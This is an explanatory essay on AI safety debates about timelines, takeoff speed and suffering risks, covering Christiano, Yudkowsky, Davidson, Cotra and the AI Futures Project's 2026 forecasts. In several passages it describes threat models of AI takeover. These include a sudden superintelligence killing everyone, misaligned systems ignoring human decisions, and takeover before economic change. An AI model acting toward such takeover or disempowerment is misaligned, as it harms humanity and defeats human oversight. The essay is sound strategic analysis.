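# Short timelines, slow takeoff and suffering risks: how three positions in AI safety differ and what each puts first

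## Three separate disagreements: when AI arrives, how fast it advances, and which outcomes are worst

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Most people in the field expect AI to eventually change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and they call AI that does so transformative AI. They disagree about when it will arrive, how fast it will advance once it reaches roughly human ability, and which bad outcomes would be worst.

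Short timelines, slow takeoff and suffering risks are positions on three separate questions, so one person can hold all three. Such a person expects AI soon, expects it to take years to move far past human ability, and thinks the most important task is to stop it from producing suffering on an enormous scale.

### Basic terms

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a very short one in January 2025, saying that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes him in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) as a leading example of short timelines.

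Forecasts of when AI will arrive depend a good deal on the level of ability being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the think tank RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put such machines to use, was 2116. Much of the public argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI of roughly human ability across all kinds of tasks, so two people who give different dates for AGI may have different things in mind.

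A single date also leaves out most of a forecast. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but he gives 80% probability to a range from three years away to a hundred. Distributions like this have a peak in the near years and a long tail, because AI can arrive decades later than expected but cannot arrive before today. The most likely year therefore falls earlier than the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used 2027 in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might develop, because it was their most likely year for AGI. Their medians were somewhat later, and they eventually added a note to the scenario to correct readers who had taken the title as a firm prediction.

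Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes a view in which such a system would need only days to months to create technologies, such as near-light-speed spacecraft, that would have taken human researchers centuries. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If AI matched human researchers in 2028 and became superintelligent in 2033, the takeoff would have lasted five years.

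Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's 2023 strategy statement, cites the company's move from the first version of GPT-3 to InstructGPT as an early example. The first version of GPT-3 continued whatever text a user typed, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions instead.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. Byrnes (2025) retells the classic scenario in *Foom & Doom 1*. A small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days or weeks, a jump known in the field as "foom". The system does not care whether humans live or die, and human extinction soon follows.

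A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. The sufferers could be humans, animals or digital minds, according to the Alignment Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* entry. One example would be an economy that ran on trillions of digital workers who were able to suffer and whose owners had no reason to treat them well.

### How slow is "slow"?

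In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*.

Usage has since shifted, and "slow takeoff" now usually means one that takes a few years. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, describes a "slow" view on which the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. "Fast" now covers anything from days to months. So Bostrom's middle category has mostly disappeared, split between "fast" and "slow". Some older usage survives in LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* entry, which describes a "soft" takeoff as one that takes years or decades.

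Calendar time is also an awkward measure, because people disagree about exactly when AI reaches human level or becomes superintelligent. For that reason, the researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff in 2018 by how quickly world output doubles, and Cotra prefers to look at how fast physical technology progresses. Under these definitions, a slow takeoff gives more warning because AI has large visible effects on the world before the most powerful systems exist, whereas it has few in a fast takeoff.

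Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why takeoff speed matters in practice. If takeoff is slow, people can test AI systems slightly below human level and involve governments before the situation becomes desperate, so they need not get everything right in advance. But many companies and states will be competing, and none will be in charge. If takeoff is fast, researchers must have a working theory of alignment beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system may control the whole process. Someone who expects a slow takeoff therefore has more reason to work on steering governments and companies, and less reason to perfect every technical detail in advance.

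### Timeline and takeoff speed are independent

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach human level, and takeoff speed is how fast it advances after that. Takeoff can be fast or slow whether AI reaches human level soon or later, which gives four combinations if we take 2030 as a rough dividing line. It is easier to find people who hold some of these combinations than others.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI soon and a fast takeoff. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the update, expects superintelligence in the same year, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). If both arrive in 2027, the takeoff will have lasted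 less than a year.

Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher who retold the foom scenario, also expects a fast takeoff, but at a later date. He believes superintelligence will come from a different, more brain-like design, and never from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. He guesses that once this design does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only zero to thirty person-years of further research. In 2025 he gave a timeline of "probably 5–25 years", but he wasn't confident in it.

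Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, best fits the view that AI will arrive later and take off slowly. Patel reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but that he expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots at simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. That would leave more than a decade of conspicuous AI before full automation. The fit is imperfect because Erdil also gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, a feedback loop in which AI that does AI research builds better AI, which then does the research faster.

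OpenAI is a well-known advocate of early arrival with slow takeoff, but no one clearly forecasts that combination. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said that many of its people considered it the safest of the four combinations of timing and speed, but also that even a transition that began slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages. The company has since described AGI as the product of steady, incremental progress with no dramatic breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Steady progress can still be rapid, so this is not quite a forecast of slow takeoff.

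| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **AI by about 2030** | AI Futures Project | No clear occupant; OpenAI called it the safest case in 2023 |
| **AI later than that** | Steven Byrnes | Ege Erdil, with some probability on a fast takeoff |

Some people take a position on how fast AI will advance but not on when it will arrive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than the speed of technical progress will. That puts them on the slow side whatever year AGI arrives. Cotra suspects that many people who do not worry much about extinction think similarly, expecting something they call AGI very soon but a transformed world only long afterwards.

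All four combinations are possible but not necessarily equally probable, and people disagree about how arrival time and takeoff speed are correlated. Cotra thinks that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect AI to arrive later, presumably because whatever slows AI progress after human level would also slow it before. OpenAI argued that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely. Both claims can be true, because Cotra's is about what one forecast implies for the other, while OpenAI's is about how starting early would affect the later pace.

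### Which outcomes are worst

People disagree about which outcomes are worst mainly because they have different values, so better forecasts would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that two decision-makers who accept the same forecasts may still reach different conclusions because they care about different things and face different constraints.

Many people in AI safety want above all to prevent human extinction or a permanent AI takeover. People with a suffering-focused view prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the main research organisation with this emphasis, says on its *About us* page that suffering, and extreme suffering especially, "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". On that view, a future with a great many flourishing people could still be terrible if it also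 contained enough extreme suffering.

This moral position doesn't imply anything about when AI will arrive or how fast it will advance. A suffering-focused person can accept the AI Futures Project's forecast in full, or Erdil's, or Byrnes's, and so can belong in any cell of the grid. The Center's statement of its mission and values commits it to none of these forecasts. Two people who agree that astronomical suffering would be the worst outcome may still disagree on the factual questions of how probable it is, or whether anyone can do much to prevent it now.

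### Where the three groups came from

The idea of a fast takeoff is the oldest of the three. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) traces it to a 1965 paper in which the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. By 2013, Yudkowsky had become the idea's best-known defender. He had debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in 2008, in dozens of essays that included Yudkowsky's "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff".

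Yudkowsky argued that once AI approached human ability, more computing power and the AI's own contributions to research would make it superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. His 2013 paper uses computer chips as an example. Human engineers had been doubling chip density about every eighteen months, but he saw no reason for the next generation of chips to take that long if minds running a million times faster took over the engineering.

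Hanson replied that change would be gradual, as it was in the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Industrialisation didn't happen at a single moment, but over decades, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded copies of human brains, which now looks less likely because machine learning has advanced faster than brain uploading. Christiano argued for gradual change without relying on uploads in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2021.

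Suffering-focused work grew up separately, within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The Foundational Research Institute began in July 2013 as part of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss and German charity, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. It became the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020. Its staff considered the old name "confusing and grandiose" for a small research group, and they now wanted to build a research community around suffering risks, or s-risks (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). They had moved to London and published a research agenda on conflict and cooperation involving transformative AI. They left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity.

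### Loose camps and a moving "soon"

These groups can be called camps if the word means only a shared emphasis. Christiano, the leading gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano was warning of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Forethought's essay compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three distributions had the same shape and overlapped over much of their range. Over the next few years, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and Erdil's moved earlier.

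The meaning of "expects AI soon" has changed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, writes in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines were those who saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. This was a bold claim, and Toner points to an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a greater than 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. People with long timelines replied that there was no sign of such AI arriving in the next 30 years, and that preparing for it was a waste of time.

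Over five years, the average expected wait for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus then fell from about 50 years to about five. "Soon" now means anything from one year to ten, and the timelines that count as long are shorter than they used to be. Erdil's median of 2040 is fourteen years away, which would have been a short timeline in 2016.

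## Paul Christiano's 2018 argument for a slow takeoff

The best-known case for a slow takeoff is the blog post *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the world before anyone built a superintelligence. Many people in AI safety instead expected the world to look fairly ordinary until one group built a superintelligence and gained an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. In his view, people who expect a slow takeoff are predicting larger and earlier effects from AI than people who expect a fast one.

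Even in a slow takeoff, Christiano expected the economy to grow faster than it ever has. He once compared the change to the Industrial Revolution happening ten to a hundred times faster.

### Why weaker AI should change the world first

Christiano starts from the familiar engineering point that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one. So someone will probably build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one.

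He then argues that the slightly worse AI would produce nearly as much economic growth and military power. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short summary of his case, Christiano says that this way of reasoning has a great track record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

The rest of the argument is about incentives. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half as much money would probably have paid for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and its owner would have made six months of absurd profits. A government could likewise have gained a large military advantage earlier and for less money. If many companies and governments are looking for such opportunities, someone will take each one soon after it appears. A series of weaker AI systems then gradually changes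 the world before superintelligence arrives.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay in an online chat, where Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He argued that at some point AI will make AI research move twice as fast. The speed might double again after another six months, then after three, and so on. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so its abilities would then be doubling roughly once a year rather than every ten seconds. He also argued that if some system could go from unimpressive to superintelligent in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, years before, and would have reached superintelligence first.

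Even a slow takeoff could be short by these numbers. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings together take less than two years.

Christiano thought the best argument against him was that humans do science and chimpanzees don't, even though their brains are similar. If a slightly worse AGI were like a chimpanzee, it wouldn't be very useful, and takeoff would probably be fast. He replied that evolution selected for individual survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that the ability of human groups to outcompete chimpanzees was almost a fluke. AI developers will be aiming at usefulness all along, so he expected it to improve steadily.

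Christiano answered other arguments for a fast takeoff in a similar way. Some people expected AI to leap ahead once it became universal, meaning able to learn to do anything given enough time. He thought developers would reach that threshold early, with systems still too weak in other ways to transform anything. Others expected a jump when AI began to improve itself, but he thought AI that was mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that was great at it. He also doubted that a single missing insight was holding back AGI, because technologies have rarely worked like that and AI has depended relatively little on key insights so far.

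### The four-year test

Christiano proposed a definition that would let people check who was right. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise the four years could include the one-year doubling, and every takeoff would count as slow.

Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output was growing by about 3–4% a year when Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed takeoff speeds, a rate that doubles it roughly every twenty years. So in a slow takeoff, world output would grow at around five times its usual rate for several years before explosive growth began.

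The same four-to-one ratio can be applied to slower growth, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. AI Impacts used it to check whether anything faster than a slow takeoff had ever happened, and found two apparent cases. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the time farming began, although it had probably never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years. In every later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution, the slower doubling came first.

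This record favours Christiano only slightly, because one of the two exceptions coincides with the start of farming, which is among the few changes in history as large as the one he was predicting. The data are also very poor, and for the earlier exception AI Impacts had to extrapolate from sparse estimates to conclude that no previous doubling had been quick enough.

The test makes it harder to expect both a slow takeoff and AI soon. If the first one-year doubling begins in January 2030, a slow takeoff requires the four-year doubling to have begun by January 2026. If output grows by an ordinary 3% in 2026, it would then have to grow by about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029. Kokotajlo noticed this tension some years ago and took the lack of growth as a reason to doubt slow takeoff. Cotra and Christiano had seen the same lack of growth but, as he described them, mostly concluded that very powerful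 AI was probably more than ten years away.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section in September 2021. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI suddenly killed everyone.

Yudkowsky's main objection was to the idea that similar technology has similar effects. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, added only a little to earlier AI techniques, but it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design, but they have far less than 10% of our effect on the world. He accepted that a powerful AI would have precursors, since people can always find precursors if they look hard enough, but he denied that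 those precursors must have large effects.

Yudkowsky used a nuclear chain reaction to show how a smooth change in a cause can produce an enormous change in the result. In a reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. If the factor is 0.999, the reaction dies out, shrinking to about one twenty-thousandth of its original size after ten thousand generations. If the factor is 1.001, it grows about twenty-thousandfold over the same number of generations. Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI could behave the same way. Mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement, but perhaps only a month or an hour before.

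He was also unconvinced by Christiano's answer about chimpanzees. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could also build nuclear power plants. So a fairly small change in design can make a mind far more general, whatever it was selected for. This shows that such a jump is possible, but not that AI developers will make it before they have built less general systems useful enough to change the economy. The two men disagreed mostly about whether they will.

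Regulation gave Yudkowsky a separate reason to expect little economic effect. He said that designing a vaccine already takes only a day and that most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it, so AI that designed one in an hour would hardly help. He expected laws and bureaucracy to hold back every AI that was too weak to get around them. Christiano replied that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse to build them.

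They also disagreed about how well investors can spot an opportunity. Christiano's argument depends on there being many competitors who know roughly which research will succeed. Yudkowsky thought that breakthroughs usually come from places where few people are investing, as with the Wright brothers' aeroplane or the first nuclear reactor. Someone might therefore spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach before anyone else spent a hundred million. Christiano answered that jumps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory enters a field previously left to individual programmers, and that they are much harder in an industry that has already spent trillions. But he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in one year.

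Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on and mostly failed, because their forecasts differed little until just before the end of the world. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large increase in programming speed well before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky did not rule that out, but he said that if AI clearly caused the economy to grow by 10% in a year, that would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own.

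Coding assistants have since improved much as Christiano expected, and he has argued that evidence like this should count against a fast takeoff. In a rough calculation in 2023, he supposed that people who expect a fast takeoff think general AI systems will be earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year just before it happens, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Revenue of $1 billion is two steps up, so these people would have given only a two-thirds chance of reaching it before takeoff. People who expect a slow takeoff would have given a chance close to one, so reaching $1 billion should shift the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, the factor is 3.

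Steven Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come from a brain-like design, rejected this calculation. He said that his belief in a fast takeoff concerns a kind of AI that does not exist yet, and implies nothing about how much money language models will make. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, whose failure to predict the half-life of tritium does not count against it. Christiano thought Byrnes's belief did have an implication for language models. If they transform the world before the brain-like design arrives, the takeoff will have been slow, so anyone who expects a fast takeoff must think that language models will not do this first.

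According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800%, and Anthropic's then tripled in one quarter of 2026. This is good evidence that AI can be very valuable before it is superintelligent, but growth this fast also shows a problem with Christiano's definition.

### Why output can be a misleading measure

Suppose that AI produces 1% of world output and that its contribution doubles every six months, while the rest of the economy stays flat. Taking output at the start as 1, output after *t* years is:

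0.99 + 0.01 × 4^*t*

4^*t* reaches 49.5 after about 2.8 years, when output has risen by only about half. Output then doubles over the next year. No four-year doubling has come before this, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI has grown at a steady rate.

Small changes in that rate are enough to reverse the result:

| AI output doubles every | First one-year doubling begins after | World output by then | Type of takeoff |
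|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 years | 1.5 times the starting level | Fast |
| 7 months | 3.7 years | 1.8 times | Fast |
| 8 months | 4.6 years | 2.2 times | Slow |
| 10 months | 7.0 years | 4.3 times | Slow |

The line between slow and fast takeoff falls where AI output roughly triples each year, a figure Christiano has also given. In a later comment, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, from 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of that probability was on futures close to the line, and he considered a sudden jump less likely than before. OpenAI's revenue at least tripled in 2025. If total AI output kept growing at that rate until it dominated the economy, the takeoff could be gradual in every way Christiano had in mind and still count as fast by his definition.

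The example treats human and AI output as separate and adds them together, but people and AI systems often produce more by working together than they would apart. Accounting for this would make the takeoff slower, because output would rise earlier, while AI still needed human help. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks would be enough by itself to cause a clearly slow takeoff.

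Economists' measures of output may also fail to show how powerful AI has become. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes much cheaper and half on goods that it doesn't affect. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, what used to cost $100 now costs $55. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the cost is still about $50. The AI in the second case might be vastly more powerful, but the output figures would barely differ.

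Kokotajlo's more fundamental objection is about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this point is what matters, and that it could easily come before the economy speeds up. A political or military takeover might take less time than building new factories and selling new products. It might also need only one very expensive AI, whereas transforming the economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers.

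Kokotajlo gives European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and it was already clear that their influence would dominate the world. World output didn't grow much faster until around 1850. But growth in the leading countries had picked up much earlier. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example. Even so, someone watching only world output would have noticed the change far too late.

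Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that make people want one. Before the point of no return, there would be smaller failures to learn from, widespread concern about the risks, many different AI systems, no single project in the lead, and a world already changing in strange ways. These conditions are harder to measure than output, and some could hold without the others, but they are much closer to what a government or a safety researcher needs to know.

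### Measuring abilities and technology instead

In January 2023, Tom Davidson avoided the problem of output by modelling what AI would be able to do, whether or not anyone used it. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. His report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy starts with an estimate of the computing power needed to train AGI with 2020 methods. Better algorithms reduce that amount each year, while companies spend more on training and buy better chips. As AI takes over parts of AI research and chip design, algorithms and chips improve faster.

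His best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective computing power as AI that could do 20% of tasks. Effective computing power includes gains from better algorithms as well as more chips. He expected it to grow by more than five times a year in this period, and possibly by a hundred times. At five times a year, the gap would take almost six years to close, and at a hundred times it would take two.

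Davidson gave about a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years, if AGI arrived this century. He gave a 25% chance that it would last less than one year and about a 20% chance that it would last more than ten. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year. These numbers depended heavily on how hard AGI would be to build. If AGI needed a hundred-thousandth of the computing power he assumed, the chance of a takeoff under three years rose from 50% to 70%.

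This forecast doesn't rely on a sudden breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it. The 2021 debate had often treated smooth progress and slow progress as the same thing, but Davidson's model shows that smooth progress can also be fast.

Davidson's model also partly settles the argument about economic effects. He thought there was only about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy. That is much closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's. However, Davidson expected AI's effects to lag behind its abilities as long as humans decided how to use it. He guessed that it would take around ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%. If AI systems were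 misaligned and ignored human decisions, their effects could instead jump all at once.

Cotra proposed another measure in February 2026. She asks readers to imagine that, in mid-2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, these fields would then make in each calendar year.

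People who expect a fast takeoff think the answer would stay small for some months, while AI improved its own software, and then jump to centuries. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI can't improve itself that quickly with software alone. It also needs robots and automated factories to make more chips, so physical technology would visibly speed up before AI could do all the science. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of extinction risk expect AI to speed up science only modestly, or just to keep it from slowing down.

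This measure makes the stakes easier to see. A country six months ahead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if those six months were worth centuries of weapons research, but probably not if they were worth only a few years. But Cotra's measure would give no more warning of a fast takeoff than Christiano's does, because physical technology wouldn't change much until AI was already superintelligent.

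### What a slow takeoff makes urgent

If Christiano is right, researchers will be able to study many of the problems of superintelligence in weaker systems first. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an early essay for the Global Priorities Project, describe present safety work as nearsighted, because nobody knows what form the most powerful AI will take. In a slow takeoff, researchers would learn much more about this while they still had time to act, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought could make safety work several times more valuable. They also expected public concern to grow to match or exceed concern about climate change, which might produce hundreds of times as much work in total as people had done before.

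How much this helps depends on whether the weaker systems have the same problems as the stronger ones. According to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a danger early, but small risks can still add up to a large one. Fifty steps that each carry a 1% chance of disaster carry a combined chance of almost 40%. Developers who have taken forty steps safely may also stop checking the next one carefully.

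A slow takeoff therefore makes complacency a more serious problem. As more people use AI without any catastrophe, warnings will sound increasingly alarmist. Societies will come to depend on AI and be less willing to give it up. They may also gradually stop making their own decisions. Most people don't check a calculator's arithmetic by hand, because the calculator is much more likely to be right than they are, so they would not notice an occasional subtle error. If people come to treat AI advice on business, war and government the same way, they could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it.

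Institutions also matter more in a slow takeoff. Outsiders are more likely to notice that a project is becoming dangerous, but they can stop it only if some institution has the authority and competence to intervene. That institution might be under great strain, because AI could cause mass unemployment well before it became superintelligent, and unemployment on that scale has often led to unrest.

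This makes it hard to know what to do in advance. A law or agency designed today may not survive the early years of the takeoff, or may no longer fit the problem. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that more general research may stay useful longer, as may people who have already thought carefully about such problems and can give advice when they arise.

Competition is the other large concern. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is more likely to lead to a multipolar outcome, a future with several powerful actors or AI systems, none of which controls the rest. The developers of a commercial AGI would probably license copies of it for many uses, and their competitors would have time to build alternatives.

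Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether a multipolar outcome would be good overall. In the short term it would probably preserve something like the existing balance of power, which would leave more time to make AI safe. The world would also be less exposed to a hidden flaw or a betrayal by a single system. But safe AI systems would have to compete with less safe ones, and any safety measure that made a system slower or less capable would put it at a disadvantage. An AI that respected human independence might also refuse to stop people from building a dangerous rival. Finally, several powerful AI systems with different goals could threaten and fight each other, a central concern of people who work on suffering risks.

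### The case for working on fast takeoff anyway

Someone who thinks a slow takeoff is more likely could still have good reason to prepare for a fast one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that far less safety work will get done if takeoff is fast, because the rest of the world won't have time to notice the problem and join in. Each piece of work done beforehand is therefore likely to make more difference.

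This effect could be large. Suppose the value of one more year of research is inversely proportional to the total amount people will ever do, and a slow takeoff would lead to a hundred times as much research as a fast one. An extra year of research is then worth a hundred times as much if takeoff is fast. Even if the chance of a fast takeoff is only 10%, research aimed at it has about eleven times the expected value of research aimed at a slow one. The two would be equal if the chance were around 1%.

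This calculation is weakest in assuming that early research would help at all in a fast takeoff. If alignment is too hard for a small field to solve in time, a little more work won't change the outcome, and the same effort would do more good in a slow takeoff where success was possible. In reply to a similar objection, Cotton-Barratt argued that it should change the conclusion only modestly, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

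He and Ord applied their argument only to technical research. People who make strategic choices can affect the speed of takeoff, so they shouldn't assume it will be fast. They should generally try to slow it, since that would allow much more safety work. Technical and strategic reasoning can lead to opposite conclusions about the same technology. AI modelled closely on the brain might be very hard to understand, which would make it especially dangerous in a fast takeoff. But it might also have trouble understanding and improving its own design, so building it could make a fast takeoff less likely.

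Cotton-Barratt has since helped write a more sceptical assessment, Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?*, which considers whether people should focus on an intelligence explosion that happens before AI has changed much else. One reason to do so is that hardly anyone else would be paying attention, so those who had prepared would have unusual influence. The assessment finds the case for this focus not very compelling, because large discontinuities in technology are rare and current AI systems already seem close to being able to drive important transformations. According to *The first type of transformative AI*, a post about the same work, influencing how these earlier systems change the world could be one of the best ways to prepare for the more powerful ones that follow.

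## The AI Futures Project's forecast that AI research will be automated in 2027

The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down. In their update of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, had given only a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029.

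The biggest reason for the change was an investigation of how fast one company, Anthropic, is improving its models. So the forecast depends heavily on whether Anthropic's progress has sped up, how much of that AI caused, and whether the speed-up will continue.

### How the project's model works

The project bases its forecasts partly on a simulation, the AI Futures Model, and partly on its members' own judgement. They describe progress by three milestones:

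- An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

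Like Davidson's model, the simulation tracks effective computing power, which grows partly through better algorithms. A company finds these by running experiments. Each experiment needs someone to write the code, chips to run it, and someone to judge whether it is worth running and what the results mean. The project calls this judgment research taste. Lifland's best guess is that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a typical researcher's.

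In the forecast, AI takes over coding first, so researchers can test more ideas. The speedup is limited because humans still choose the experiments, and running them still takes chips. As AI gets better at choosing experiments, the same chips produce more progress. Better algorithms then arrive faster, the next AI is better at both coding and choosing experiments, and research speeds up again.

In August 2026, the project added a delay to this loop, because a company has to train a new model before better algorithms can make its AI smarter. The delay made very fast takeoffs less likely in the simulation.

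The simulation also needs an estimate of how far away an Automated Coder is. The project originally used measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. But nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to be an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would be enough.

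Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore introduced a method they liked better. They estimate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (current uplift − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

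Here *d* is the number of months that uplift minus 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, *d* at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose a longer one, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

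### How the forecasts moved

In the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland thought this was probably too early. His median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, was 2030, although the project's model at the time gave December 2028.

The project released the AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was then late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026 their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from an 80% success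 rate on three-year tasks to the same rate on one-year tasks.

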